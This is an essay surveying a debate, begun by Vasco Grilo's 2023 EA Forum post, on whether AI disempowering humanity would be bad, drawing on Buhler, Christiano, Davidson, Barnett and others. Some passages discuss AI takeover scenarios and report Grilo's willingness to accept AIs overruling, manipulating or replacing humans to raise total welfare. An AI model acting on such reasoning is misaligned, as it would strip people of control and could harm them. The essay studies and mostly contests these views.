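# Would it be bad if AI disempowered humanity? Vasco Grilo's question and Jim Buhler's arguments

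## What Grilo asked, and whether smarter agents would act better

In writing about AI risk, disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over the future to AI, whether or not they die out. In an AI takeover, AI systems cause this by seizing power. People who work to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, generally count a takeover among the outcomes they most want to prevent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, quotes Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on people's ratings of its answers, as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years."

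Losing control and dying out can happen separately. An asteroid could end humanity without putting anyone else in charge, and a takeover could leave billions of people alive with no say over what happens next, much as chimpanzees live today wherever people let them. Christiano's own definition, which Wells recorded at the same lectures (*Driverless*, 2026), is only about control. Under it, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or shortly after. Even if nobody died, he said, a takeover would end human sovereignty.

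Almost everyone agrees that the deaths would be bad. How to value the loss of control is less obvious if we count the interests of every being that may exist in the future, not just humans.

### The post of June 2023

On 10 June 2023, Vasco Grilo (2023) posted *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The post has four short paragraphs.

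Grilo begins by observing that people almost always assume disempowerment by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be bad. He asks whether anyone is justified in being confident of that, and whether this is an under-discussed "crucial consideration", an effective altruist term for a question whose answer could overturn one's priorities. Any answer depends on what would happen instead. Grilo does not say explicitly what that is, but the rest of his post implies a future that humans go on shaping.

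In his second paragraph, Grilo says that most people, himself included, would rather see a random species go extinct than their own. He attributes this mostly to self-preservation, then considers one reason an altruist could accept, which is that humans are better able than other species to improve the future. But if humans have that ability because of their intelligence, a more intelligent agent should do better still, "at least under moral realism", the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If intelligence gives no such advantage, he asks why we should be confident that humans would do better than other species.

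This dilemma can be avoided if humans are better custodians than other animals because of something besides intelligence, or because of intelligence combined with a particular history. One reply to the post traced human altruism to kin selection and reputation in groups, a past that an AI would not share. The paragraph also starts from a preference about extinction, while the title concerns disempowerment. A person can think human extinction would be terrible and still be unsure whether humans should permanently control everything else.

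Grilo then turns to what AI developers should aim for. Aligning an AI means making it pursue the goals its designers intend, usually some version of human values. He thinks that from "the point of view of the universe", a phrase from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, the target should be impartial value, which counts the same whoever has it, whether human, animal, alien or machine. He does not know how far the two targets differ, but he warns against "surprising and suspicious convergence", the convenient discovery that what suits us by one standard is also best by a quite different one. Human values come from the evolution and culture of one species, so it would be a striking coincidence if they matched what is best for all beings.

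In the last paragraph, Grilo declines to side with effective accelerationists, who want faster AI progress, even though doubting that disempowerment is bad might seem to put him on their side. Aligning AI with impartial value seems harder to him than aligning it with human value, so he thinks the work needs more time. This is in slight tension with his second paragraph. If superior intelligence led by itself to better conduct, a capable enough system would solve the harder alignment problem on its own. His caution about speed makes sense only if he takes seriously the possibility that intelligence is not enough.

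The post compares AI with humans, and humans with other species, but does not cover alien civilizations. A month earlier, in May 2023, Jim Buhler, another writer on the forum, had written about the values that space-faring civilizations are likely to hold.

### What EdoArad asked

A reader with the username EdoArad noticed the same tension within hours. The opening paragraphs suggested to him that Grilo was claiming superintelligent AI would be good by default. The later ones suggested a more modest claim, that people should try to install good values in AI and that human values may not be the best ones available. He restated the modest claim and asked whether he had understood it correctly.

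Grilo replied that he leaned the other way. He guessed that the rise of humans had been good for the universe even though it disempowered other animal species. By analogy, his intuition was that superintelligent AI would be good for the universe too, "even if it disempowers humans by default", but he did not really know.

The two versions need very different evidence. The modest one requires only a gap between human values and impartial value, which is easy to believe. The bolder one requires a reason to expect that whatever AI people happen to build will use the power it takes well. Grilo's only precedent for this is the human takeover, and whether that went well is open to dispute. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion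 land animals a year. If those animals suffer as much as they appear to, an impartial observer could reasonably judge that the rise of humans has so far been bad for most of the beings it affected. On moral progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people today are products of the process that led to modern values, so it is unsurprising that they approve of the result. The same applies to a human who judges that the human takeover went well.

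### Seven conditions for acting on a moral truth

The remaining premise is that if moral realism is true, more intelligent agents might do better. A natural argument for it is that more intelligent agents find more truths in mathematics and physics, so if ethics also has truths, they should find more of those too. But they would act better as a result only if knowing what is good also motivated them to bring it about. Grilo raises the premise as a question and does not defend it.

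Buhler's *What values will control the Future?* (March 2023) began a series of five posts about the values that powerful civilizations are likely to hold. A second series, *On Cluelessness*, is about being unable to say whether an action's overall effects are good or bad, even in expectation.

The relevant post dates from April 2023, two months before Grilo's. Buhler (2023), in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, addresses longtermists, people who give great weight to effects on the far future, many of whom seem to him to hope that our successors or some superintelligence will eventually act on a moral truth. He has some sympathy for moral realism and does not deny that people should try to do what is right. His claim is a forecast, and he changed the title after publication because the original, "It Doesn't Matter what the Moral Truth might be", had suggested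 otherwise. For agents to do what is objectively best, he argues, all of the following must hold:

1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find it and to recognize it for what it is.
3. The agents find something that they recognize as a moral truth.
4. They accept it unconditionally, even if it is highly counterintuitive.
5. What they found really is the moral truth.
6. They succeed in acting on it.
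7. They stick to it forever, with no drift in their values.

On the first condition, Buhler finds it plausible that some experiences are objectively good or bad, but he is highly sceptical of moral truths that do not depend on sentience, the capacity to have experiences. On the second, he sees no reason to assume that anyone could identify the moral truth with enough certainty, especially if it is more complicated than "pleasure is good and suffering is bad." The third and fourth can fail because agents may dislike the moral truth they find. He cites the essayist Brian Tomasik, who wrote that he would read a book that revealed the moral truth out of interest, then go on doing what he was most moved to do.

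Listing seven conditions makes almost any outcome look unlikely, so the probability of each one matters. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all seven would hold about 48% of the time. At 80% each, the chance would be 21%, and at 50%, less than 1%. Buhler gives no numbers. Several of the conditions plausibly become easier to meet as agents become more intelligent, which would support Grilo's premise.

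Buhler thinks greater power will not help because of competition. Within a civilization, he expects the agents whose values best suit survival, replication and expansion to win out over time, and he sees no reason why the moral truth should be especially well suited to those things. He illustrates this with two countries racing to settle space. Denmark wants to follow the moral truth, which is to maximize X − Y, where X is something valuable and Y something disvaluable. France wants to occupy as much territory as possible. While spreading and arming themselves, the Danes must also spend effort making sure that their colonies produce X without too much Y. They may even conclude that they should not colonize at all, because a conflict with France would create too much Y. The French can put everything into expansion. So even if many civilizations converged on the moral truth, those that did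 not would end up with most of the territory. Buhler says that how much this matters depends on whether the moral truth happens to lie close to the goals that most favour expansion, which he doubts.

The argument fits best when many AI systems with different goals compete for resources, because they are then in roughly the same position as the Danes and the French. A single system that had already beaten every rival would face no such pressure until it met a competitor from elsewhere, so it could act on any scruples it had. A commenter on the post made a related point about value lock-in, a state in which the values that govern a civilization can no longer change. If the first colonists' values stay more or less permanently fixed, selection has little variation to work on, and the mature civilization ends up about as expansionist as its most expansionist founders.

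### Whether power requires philosophy

The best objection to the competition argument came from Wei Dai, who has long written about metaethics and AI. He suggested that there may be a general ability, "doing philosophy", that uncovers many kinds of truth, and that a civilization may need both to have this ability and to be motivated by its results to become truly powerful. He noted that philosophy seems to have helped the West become dominant by giving it logic and science. If he is right, competition favours agents who find the moral truth, and agents who care only about expansion are a minor presence that more sophisticated minds tend to absorb. Dai said he was very uncertain about this and had little idea what doing philosophy consists of.

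Buhler said that he had not seriously considered a selection effect in favour of moral truth, and that the comment had changed his view somewhat. He granted that very capable civilizations might well meet conditions three to seven. But he did not grant this for the first two, since no amount of capability can create a moral truth or make an undiscoverable one discoverable. He also thought that Dai's argument required the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false. According to that thesis, an agent can combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any final goal. Field reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the Toronto lectures are named, gave his audience a practical version of the thesis, telling them that being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things.

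Another commenter replied that the thesis could be false for some processes that produce agents, such as natural selection, and true for others, such as Q-learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action is best in each situation. If evolution tends to tie intelligence to something like moral concern and reward-based training does not, then the human case is little guide to AI, and Grilo's precedent is much weaker. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that the two processes differ in this way.

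Dai's historical example is weaker than his general idea. Another commenter replied that the West's rise involved several genocides, colonization and two world wars, and that logic and science helped because they led to firearms, better ships and antibiotics. If so, philosophy gave the West power without making it good, and competition could favor inquiry that leads to weapons without favoring inquiry into ethics.

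In a different reply, a commenter told Buhler that the moral truth can still influence agents who don't follow it perfectly. The commenter argued that humans fail conditions four to seven, yet moral facts sometimes change what they do. Buhler agreed, adding that the more complex or fragile the moral truth is, the further from it we should expect agents to end up. His agreement matters because Grilo's question is comparative, so an AI could miss several of the seven conditions and still do better than humans, who also miss several.

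Humans can't count on meeting the conditions with AI's help either. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people who kept power and had superintelligent advisers would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They expect such advice to clear up factual mistakes and plain errors of reasoning, but they doubt that people would converge, because those who start from different values and trust different ways of reflecting could reason without error and still reach very different conclusions. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, they write, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. Some people may also have no interest in acting on what they conclude. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of what it could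 be. So even if Buhler is right that a powerful AI would probably not act on the moral truth, that alone is no reason to prefer human control, because his seven conditions apply to our descendants too.

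## AI in control compared with humans in control

If we can't count on either humans or AI to find a moral truth and act on it, we have to compare the values each would have. A commenter called quinn answered Grilo with what quinn described as the rough consensus in AI safety, that human values are "a decent bet at proxying impartial value". quinn expected humans to do better by impartial standards than an agent whose utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them) was picked at random from all possible ones.

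### Why a random draw looks bad

quinn based this on two claims about what people want. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that no short computer program could specify them. People want friendship, knowledge, freedom, novelty, fairness and much else for their own sake, and these wants do not reduce to one another. The other claim is that value is fragile, so that leaving out even a small part of the list could lead to a future most of us would find unacceptable. If you get nine digits of a friend's ten-digit phone number right, you don't reach someone who is 90% like your friend.

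Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, gave examples in *Value is Fragile* (2009) of minds that lack one human value. A mind with every human value except our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted to feel it was making discoveries, but did not care whether they were real, would spend eternity deceiving itself. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible. If a good future required ten separate values, and a random agent had a one in ten chance of having each, it would have all of them one time in ten billion.

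Grilo asked quinn for evidence and pointed out that these claims are about *human* values. They suggest that a random agent would build a future that humans dislike, but Grilo wanted to know whether that future would be bad when everyone's interests count. He also said that a universe full of paperclips, the usual example of a worthless AI goal, could plausibly be good "as long as the superintelligent AI is having a good time" making them. quinn answered that "human" was only shorthand, and that the ability to tolerate different values at all is also at stake. quinn called Grilo's view of the paperclips a niche and extreme form of utilitarianism, and doubted that its conclusions would hold up for anyone unsure which moral theory is right.

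Matthew Barnett developed Grilo's side in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He sees no contradiction in a civilization of conscious paperclip makers who enjoy their work. A person's desire for a luxury wristwatch seems to him no worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and satisfying either desire could be good for the one who has it. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once.

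A commenter on Barnett's post replied that agents who try to create good lives could get far more value from the same computing power than agents who produce good experiences as a by-product. A paperclip maker would build only as many minds as its paperclips required, and those minds might not feel anything. Grilo's paperclip universe might therefore be better than an empty one but still lack most of the value it could have had.

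### What AI inherits from people

Grilo's other answer was that an AI's values won't be drawn at random. He was replying to a commenter called rime, who had told a self-described "just-so story" about how humans came to care about strangers. In this story, altruism began with kin selection, which favours helping relatives who carry the same genes. Once animals could recognize individuals and remember how they behaved, they benefited from helping those who would help in return. Language and gossip then spread reputations through whole groups, so anyone who cheated one person lost everybody's trust. Human brains generalized the habit of being good to others, and culture sustained it even where it no longer helped anyone's genes. In rime's view, people who want to help everybody everywhere are overgeneralizing from this history, and a random AI is unlikely to have been through anything similar.

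Grilo agreed that full alignment with human values would be better than random values. But he expected developers to train a superintelligent AI on human data, which would align it "somewhat" with human values, and he hoped its values might then improve, as ours have. If he is right, an AI could learn altruism from us without going through the history that produced it. rime was less hopeful that an AI's values would improve, and did not expect even the human moral circle to keep expanding unless people worked at it.

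A commenter named Rohin gave a simple model under Barnett's post that shows how much difference partial inheritance could make. In the model, an agent could have any of a million values, and humanity has a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity gives yours a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI with S random values has an S in 1,000,000 chance of including yours, and gives them a weight of 1/S if it does, so their expected weight is 1/1,000,000 whatever S is. Alignment therefore looks a thousand times better. But if the unaligned AI takes half its values, by weight, from the human thousand, yours get about 1/2,000, and alignment looks only twice as good. If value is fragile, though, an AI with half of our values may produce much less than half of what we care about.

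There is some evidence that models keep what they learn from text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Brian Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to steer it towards what people prefer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency", roughly competence and getting things done, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion", or warmth towards others. The difference remained even when the researchers used the same preference data and training process, and they traced it to the pretrained models.

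Models may also absorb a flattering version of human values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places the leading models outside the normal human range. Closed-source models were 87% further from the average human than two people typically are from each other, and open-source models were 43% further. But most of them sat at the edge of human values that people publicly endorse, probably because training text and human ratings favor the values people profess. This fits Grilo's prediction better than it fits a random draw. It doesn't show what these systems would do with unchecked power, and Barnett himself accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences.

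In January 2024 Grilo added to the thread a quotation from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI takeover. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares says he would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had their own kind of fun, but he expects AI to leave the future "bleak and desolate". He says people have selfish desires, such as his own for vanilla ice cream, and inclusive ones, such as wanting aliens to get whatever aliens enjoy. The inclusive desires are human values too, he argues, and other minds won't have them automatically. An ant queen, for example, wouldn't wish us well just because we wish her well. Soares says he is stating this position rather than defending it.

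Christiano objected in the comments that humans care slightly about what powerless creatures want, so an AI might care enough to leave us a trillionth of the universe's resources. He still gave a takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Another commenter worried that an AI with a trace of human kindness might also have some human cruelty. A trillionth of the resources could decide whether humans survive, but it matters little for Grilo's purposes because impartial value depends mostly on what happens to the rest.

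### Keeping the option open

Christiano had considered much the same question in May 2018, when he asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather put it in charge than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. He thought that some unaligned AIs would qualify. If forced to guess, he would say that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align it, though he said more thought might move that figure to zero or above 90%. He warned against picturing AI as our children, saying it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximizing some strange equivalent of profit.

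He still strongly preferred an aligned AI to an unaligned one, even one that was probably a good successor, because an aligned AI keeps our options open and gives us more time to think before doing anything irreversible. When Grilo asked why an unaligned AI would have less option value, quinn pointed to the risk of lock-in. People with an aligned AI could study the question for a century and then hand over control if that seemed best, but an AI that had taken control for its own purposes would have no reason to hand it back.

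This is a better argument for human control than quinn's original one because it doesn't require human values to be especially good, though it does require humans to stay willing to change their minds and to act when they do. Barnett doubts that keeping humans in charge is as neutral as it sounds. Today's people will die and leave the world to others whose values may differ, and he notes that utilitarianism didn't really exist 500 years ago. So a utilitarian who trusts future humans is already betting on how values will change. Rohin replied that he shares more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his.

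Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, worries instead that humans will keep the option and never use it well. Few people spend much time working out how to do the most good, and many keep doing things they believe are wrong. The blogger guesses that a future nobody steers by moral reasoning would have less than 10% of the value of a compromise among reasonable moral theories, and that the compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future. If both guesses are right, the unsteered future would have less than 1% of the value of the best one. But Bentham's Bulldog wants people to hand over most decisions only after they have strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, have tested the AIs on less important decisions, and have made sure the AIs will keep revising their values. This is compatible with Christiano's advice to align AI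 first and decide about successors later.

### The kind of agent that takes over

The comparison so far has been between typical humans and typical AIs, but an AI that seizes power may not be typical. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay by Tom Davidson, compares an AI takeover with one by a person or small group using AI. Davidson expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers try to reward models for being helpful and honest. Developers can also monitor models far more closely than any society monitors its members.

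He then considers only the cases in which a takeover happens. We know roughly what most people want, such as love, friendship, pleasure and games, but much less about what future AIs will want. Their values could therefore turn out much better or much worse than we expect. If only agents with bad values seize power, this wider range of possible values counts against AI.

An invented example shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose humans' values score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs' values score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Both follow a bell curve, higher scores are better, and any agent scoring below −2 would take over if it could. The average AI then has better values than the average human, but among agents that would take over, AIs average about −3.6 and humans about −2.4. About 16% of the AIs are in this group, compared with 2% of the humans.

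Davidson doesn't think a line like this is quite right, because whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law, cooperates and accepts correction, and only partly on its long-term goals. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad. If willingness to take over had nothing to do with goals, the averages in my example would stay at 1 and 0, and AI would still have the higher average.

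Humans who seize power are unlikely to be typical either. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed, and some could be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. But a tyrant who was cruel mainly to gain power might have less reason to be cruel once secure. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human might make. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but admits he is extrapolating from how AIs are trained today. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward finishing the job efficiently, and he thinks AIs with such drives might waste large parts of the future.

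Grilo guessed that superintelligent AI, including AI that disempowers humans, would be good for the universe, but he didn't say how humans would lose control. If they lose it through a takeover, we should expect the AI to have worse values than a typical superintelligent AI would. If they give it up voluntarily after careful testing, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, we don't have this reason for pessimism.

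The result also depends on which humans would otherwise be in charge. Davidson's conclusion is about dictators, and it doesn't show that an AI takeover would be better than a future in which power stays widely shared. But successful alignment does not guarantee that kind of future. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma: AI with roughly human-level general abilities may take over if it is misaligned, but if a group of humans controls it, that group gains unparalleled power.

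### Replacing people to create more welfare

On 23 November 2023, a commenter called dr_s asked Grilo what he meant by "good to the universe", and argued that disempowerment looks bad whatever the answer. If the "real morality" is completely alien to what humans aspire to, dr_s asked, why should we care about it, and why would an AI understand it when we seem to be moving further away from it? If real morality resembles ours, dr_s argued, then an AI that disempowers us without needing to is evil. dr_s added that any sufficiently nice AI would know that we don't want to be disempowered.

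Grilo's view is roughly an intermediate possibility, that the right morality could agree with ours about most things but give more weight to beings who don't exist yet. By "good" he meant more total hedonistic utility, which is pleasant conscious experience minus unpleasant experience. For example, he thought a world would be clearly worse than another if the only difference were that he was tortured for an extra hour. dr_s accepted that suffering is a real physical event, but replied that we can't learn from physics whether to care about total or average welfare, or how to compare one being's experiences with another's.

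Grilo then said he would favour disempowerment if humans in 2100 decided to keep the energy use of humans and AIs below 2100 levels forever, and never to let either leave Earth. In that case, he would be happy for advanced AIs to cause human extinction, ideally painlessly, if this gave the AIs the energy to run digital minds with good lives. He did not want extinction any time soon, because he thought people should have longer to think before deploying a system that might take control of the universe.

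dr_s compared this to the colonization of the Americas. The colonists could have argued that the land would support far more people with their farming methods, and that those people would live more comfortably than the natives did. On Grilo's reasoning, killing a few million people to make room for over 100 million modern Americans would have been good. dr_s added that anyone who accepts this gives every group that thinks it could do better a reason to attack the others. For dr_s, the free choices of people who already exist come first, and that includes a choice by all of humanity to die out.

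Grilo conceded that his view can justify genocide in principle. He doubted that it would in practice, because the replacement itself must also maximize welfare, and brutal colonization is very unlikely to be the best way to do that. He added that a superintelligent AI could persuade humans to accept its plans, or change their preferences so that they were happy with the plans. dr_s found brainwashing people into consent repugnant, and asked what would be wrong with instantly vaporizing 50,000 hunter-gatherers to make room for five million people living as people in rich countries do. Grilo did not answer the question directly.

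His requirement protects the humans of 2100 more than either of them noticed. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted energy for digital minds could ignore the ban, leave for space and let everyone on Earth live. By Grilo's standard, it should do so if people's lives are worth more than the small amount of energy they use. In that case, his example is a reason to overrule humans but only a weak reason to kill them. However, this protects people only if killing them is unnecessary, and dr_s thinks killing them would be wrong even if it were necessary.

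### Total and average welfare

The discussion then moved to how to add up welfare. dr_s asked why a billion very happy people should be any worse than a trillion people who are merely okay. For example, each of the billion might have a welfare of 100, and each of the trillion a welfare of 1.

| World | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people at 100 | 10^11 | 100 |
| A trillion people at 1 | 10^12 | 1 |

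The larger population is ten times better under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare, while the smaller one is a hundred times better if outcomes are ranked by average welfare. Bentham's Bulldog also mentions critical-level theories, on which a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. With a threshold of 2, the billion people are worth 9.8 × 10^10 and the trillion are worth −10^12, so the larger population is worse than an empty world.

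dr_s leaned towards averaging, while admitting that it has flaws. It does not protect humans by itself. If a single AI with a welfare of 1,000 replaced ten billion people at 50, the average would rise from 50 to 1,000, even though the total would collapse. What rules this out for dr_s is the separate principle that existing people's choices come first.

Grilo objected that if only the average matters, a world in which 10^100 people are tortured is no worse than a world in which one person is tortured just as badly. dr_s accepted this, because someone about to be born into either world would be certain to be tortured, and thought the larger world seems worse only because we imagine a terrible history behind it. Grilo then removed the history by supposing that you must press one of two buttons at the beginning of the universe. One creates 10^100 people who will be tortured for 100 years, and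 the other creates a single such person. dr_s still called the two worlds equally bad and saw no way to choose between them, but Grilo thought the choice obviously mattered. He added that if life on Earth contains more suffering than happiness once we count animals, then on the averaging view it would be no worse to copy Earth's ecosystems across the universe. I find Grilo more convincing here, since each extra victim has an experience that is bad for them however many others there are. But someone who rejects averaging doesn't have to accept his view about replacement, because they can think that more torture is always worse and still refuse to kill people to make room for happier ones.

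Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Soares and Grilo would both welcome a future full of strange, happy minds, so they mostly disagree about what AI will do and whether it will feel anything. The disputes over how much AI inherits from human data, what kinds of agents seize power and whether humans would use their options well are also factual. But Grilo and dr_s could agree on every fact about the humans of 2100 and still disagree about whether an AI may replace them. The paperclip argument raises both a factual question, whether the AI enjoys its work, and an ethical one, whether that enjoyment would be enough.

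The ethical disagreements can change what people work on. Barnett concludes that aligning AI is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian, but clearly good for anyone who cares mainly about preserving the human species or about people alive today. Grilo commented on Barnett's post that misaligned AI "not being clearly bad" was one reason he had been moving from AI safety to animal welfare.

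## Aliens in control compared with humans or AI

If humanity died out and left no AI behind, an alien civilization might settle the space our descendants would have settled. How bad our extinction would be depends partly on what that civilization would do there. Grilo didn't discuss this, but it is relevant to his question because people who worry about existential risk often group AI takeover with human extinction, and aliens could settle that space far more easily after an extinction than after a takeover.

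In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that space colonization by anyone else would probably be worse than colonization by our descendants, whether the latter would be good or bad. They considered three possible replacements for our descendants. Another species could develop technology and leave Earth, which has hundreds of millions of habitable years left. Extraterrestrials might expand into our region if we never do, and a misaligned AI that had wiped us out might colonize space itself. They thought colonization by our descendants would be better than colonization by an AI with arbitrary values on nearly all moral views. They admit that they can only guess whether another civilization would be more compassionate than us, so they base their argument on reflected preferences, the ones a person would hold after ideal reflection.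 Ours probably depend on human culture or the structure of the human brain, so they probably overlap more with our descendants' preferences than with those of other civilizations.

This affects pessimists more than optimists. In their example, Ana expects our descendants to do more harm than good in space. She should expect a replacement to do even more harm, which gives her a reason to want humanity to survive. Chris expects our descendants to do good. If the replacement would do harm, he has an extra reason to prevent extinction. If it would only do less good, extinction would be less bad than he thought.

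### Selection for expansion

Buhler disputed this argument in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (July 2023). He rejects the idea that values are worse because they don't depend on being human. He also thinks competition would remove much of the difference between humans and aliens before either controlled much of space.

The second point relies on the competition argument he had illustrated with Denmark and France. He set out the general form of that argument in May 2023 as the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so nearly any agent has some reason to expand, but some values favour expansion more than others. The civilizations that end up with the most territory should therefore tend to have "grabby" values, which favour rapid expansion.

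Selection can happen within a civilization or between civilizations. The economist Robin Hanson described the first kind in 1998, arguing that far from the origin of a wave of colonization, the settlers at the front will mostly be those who value whatever it takes to stay there. In the second kind, civilizations compete, and the grabbier ones get more territory. Unless value lock-in comes early, Buhler expects selection within a civilization to matter much more, because it has far more variation to work on. A civilization that fixed its values before it spread would face only competition from outside.

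Competition from other civilizations may be weak. A reader pointed out that with good propulsion, even a mildly grabby civilization would travel at close to the speed of light, so an extremely grabby one could hardly go faster. If so, a civilization that locked in humane values early might keep them and most of its territory.

### The cost of caring about suffering

Buhler applies the thesis to one value by imagining two groups competing for the same planet, solar system or larger region. One group has what he calls humane values, so it values things like pleasure and disvalues suffering. The other, the "positive utilitarians", values pleasure and disvalues nothing.

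The humane group predicts that if it expanded as fast as possible, it would cause x units of suffering for every 10 units of value. Buhler calls this ratio, x/10, its disvalue penalty. He sets the units so that the group thinks one unit of value makes up for one unit of suffering. If x is 3, the group counts a gain of 7 where the positive utilitarians count 10, and if x is above 10, it would rather not expand. The positive utilitarians have a penalty of 0 whatever x is. Like France in Buhler's earlier example, they can put everything into expansion, while the humane group, like Denmark, holds back to limit the harm. Buhler concludes that, other things being equal, the agents who end up with the most space will care little about suffering, and he calls this the Upside-focused Colonist Curse.

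Any agent that disvalues something has a penalty of this kind, but Buhler thinks suffering carries an unusually large one. He contrasts it with the case of Bob, who values buildings, disvalues trees, and is unlikely to fill a galaxy with trees by accident. Suffering is easier to cause, because pain-like signals may be useful for training minds to do many tasks. Pleasure and suffering are also much closer than buildings and trees, so a small error in a project to create pleasure could produce suffering instead. Sadists could also obtain the technology for creating happy minds.

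One objection is that the humane group could expand first and reflect later. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who want to fill space with rich, happy lives would be nearly as competitive as agents who only want to spread, since both should begin by grabbing resources. Buhler accepts much of this for agents who only want to create good things, but he thinks some kinds of suffering must be addressed before or during expansion. A civilization must prepare for conflict with others before it meets them. If colonization itself uses simulations or computer programs that can suffer, the suffering happens during the expansion. A humane group would also want early protection against anyone corrupting its values, because it has more to lose if those values become something similar but terrible.

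These replies show that caring puts a group at a disadvantage, but not that the disadvantage is large. It might be very small for a group that spent 1% of its resources on precautions. Buhler's other replies depend on psychology. Today, people who care most about suffering tend to be sceptical of colonizing space, and they may object more to causing suffering than to failing to prevent it. He thinks both tendencies could extend to our successors and to aliens, but his evidence comes only from humans.

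He also considers whether the humane group could join the positive utilitarians and urge them to be careful. He expects the group to try, but he expects the project to push out or ignore anyone who slows it down.

### Doubts about the selection

Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already asked whether evolution would eliminate concern for others. They drew on Christiano, who argued that selection favours patience more than selfishness. Patient altruists would see that they need power to do good later, so they would seek it as eagerly as anyone and cooperate against rivals who expanded without limit. Brauner and Grosse-Holz added that future generations might stop the competition by coordinating under a single authority. Brian Tomasik thought Christiano's argument valid but warned against relying on it, since humane values have only mild control over the world today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded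 that future agents will probably keep a considerable share of concern for others.

A commenter called CMD raised two objections with Buhler. CMD argued that forecasts of the distant future usually fail, so there is no reason to expect a selection effect to dominate without evidence that it explains a good deal of history. CMD also argued that strong selection doesn't make everything alike, since biological evolution has produced both crabs and lions, and cultures under similar pressures have developed very differently.

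Charlie Guthmann replied that crabs and lions differ in most ways but are both selfish. Someone who saw only a picture of a rainforest couldn't name the species in it, but could guess that most of them look after themselves and their close relatives. Buhler's prediction is likewise about a single trait. Guthmann also noted that human and alien values needn't converge for the argument to work. Suppose a human future is worth 2, and the civilization that would replace it is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3. The replacement will differ from us, but its expected value is also 2. CMD agreed. Not needing convergence makes the argument easier to defend, though it still requires a reason to put humans near the middle of the range.

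Other readers suggested ways that concern for suffering might win. One cited the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that only open, self-correcting societies can keep gaining knowledge, and that they improve morally as well as scientifically. This resembles Wei Dai's suggestion that power may require philosophy, and the same doubt applies. Will Aldred suggested that agents horrified by suffering might trigger false vacuum decay, which nobody could outcompete. This is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Buhler said he knew nothing about the physics but thought selection was less likely to favour such agents, at least within a civilization.

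Another commenter asked why such a long period of selection hadn't already removed concern for suffering. Buhler answered with Hanson's idea that people in rich countries live in a "Dream Time", an unusual period in which they can survive with almost any values. He doesn't expect this to last once space colonization begins. He said he was deeply uncertain about how much the curse matters, and none of the commenters offered a measurement.

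### When aliens would be no worse

Buhler concludes that if selection is strong, the grabbiest aliens and the grabbiest humans would care similarly little about suffering, and alien control might be no worse than control by our successors. This conclusion depends on two conditions. First, sentience must be common enough among civilizations that we have no strong reason to think grabby aliens are less likely than grabby humans to value things like pleasure. Second, the person judging must be impartial and not value a good thing more because humans made it. Buhler fully accepts the second condition but is unsure of the first, so he allows that grabby humans might be somewhat more likely to spread pleasure.

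The time aliens would take to arrive could also favour human control. Even if they would eventually do what we would have done, they might arrive millions of years later, and the region would hold nothing of value until then. The longer they would take, the more this matters, but it favours human control only if a human future would be good on balance.

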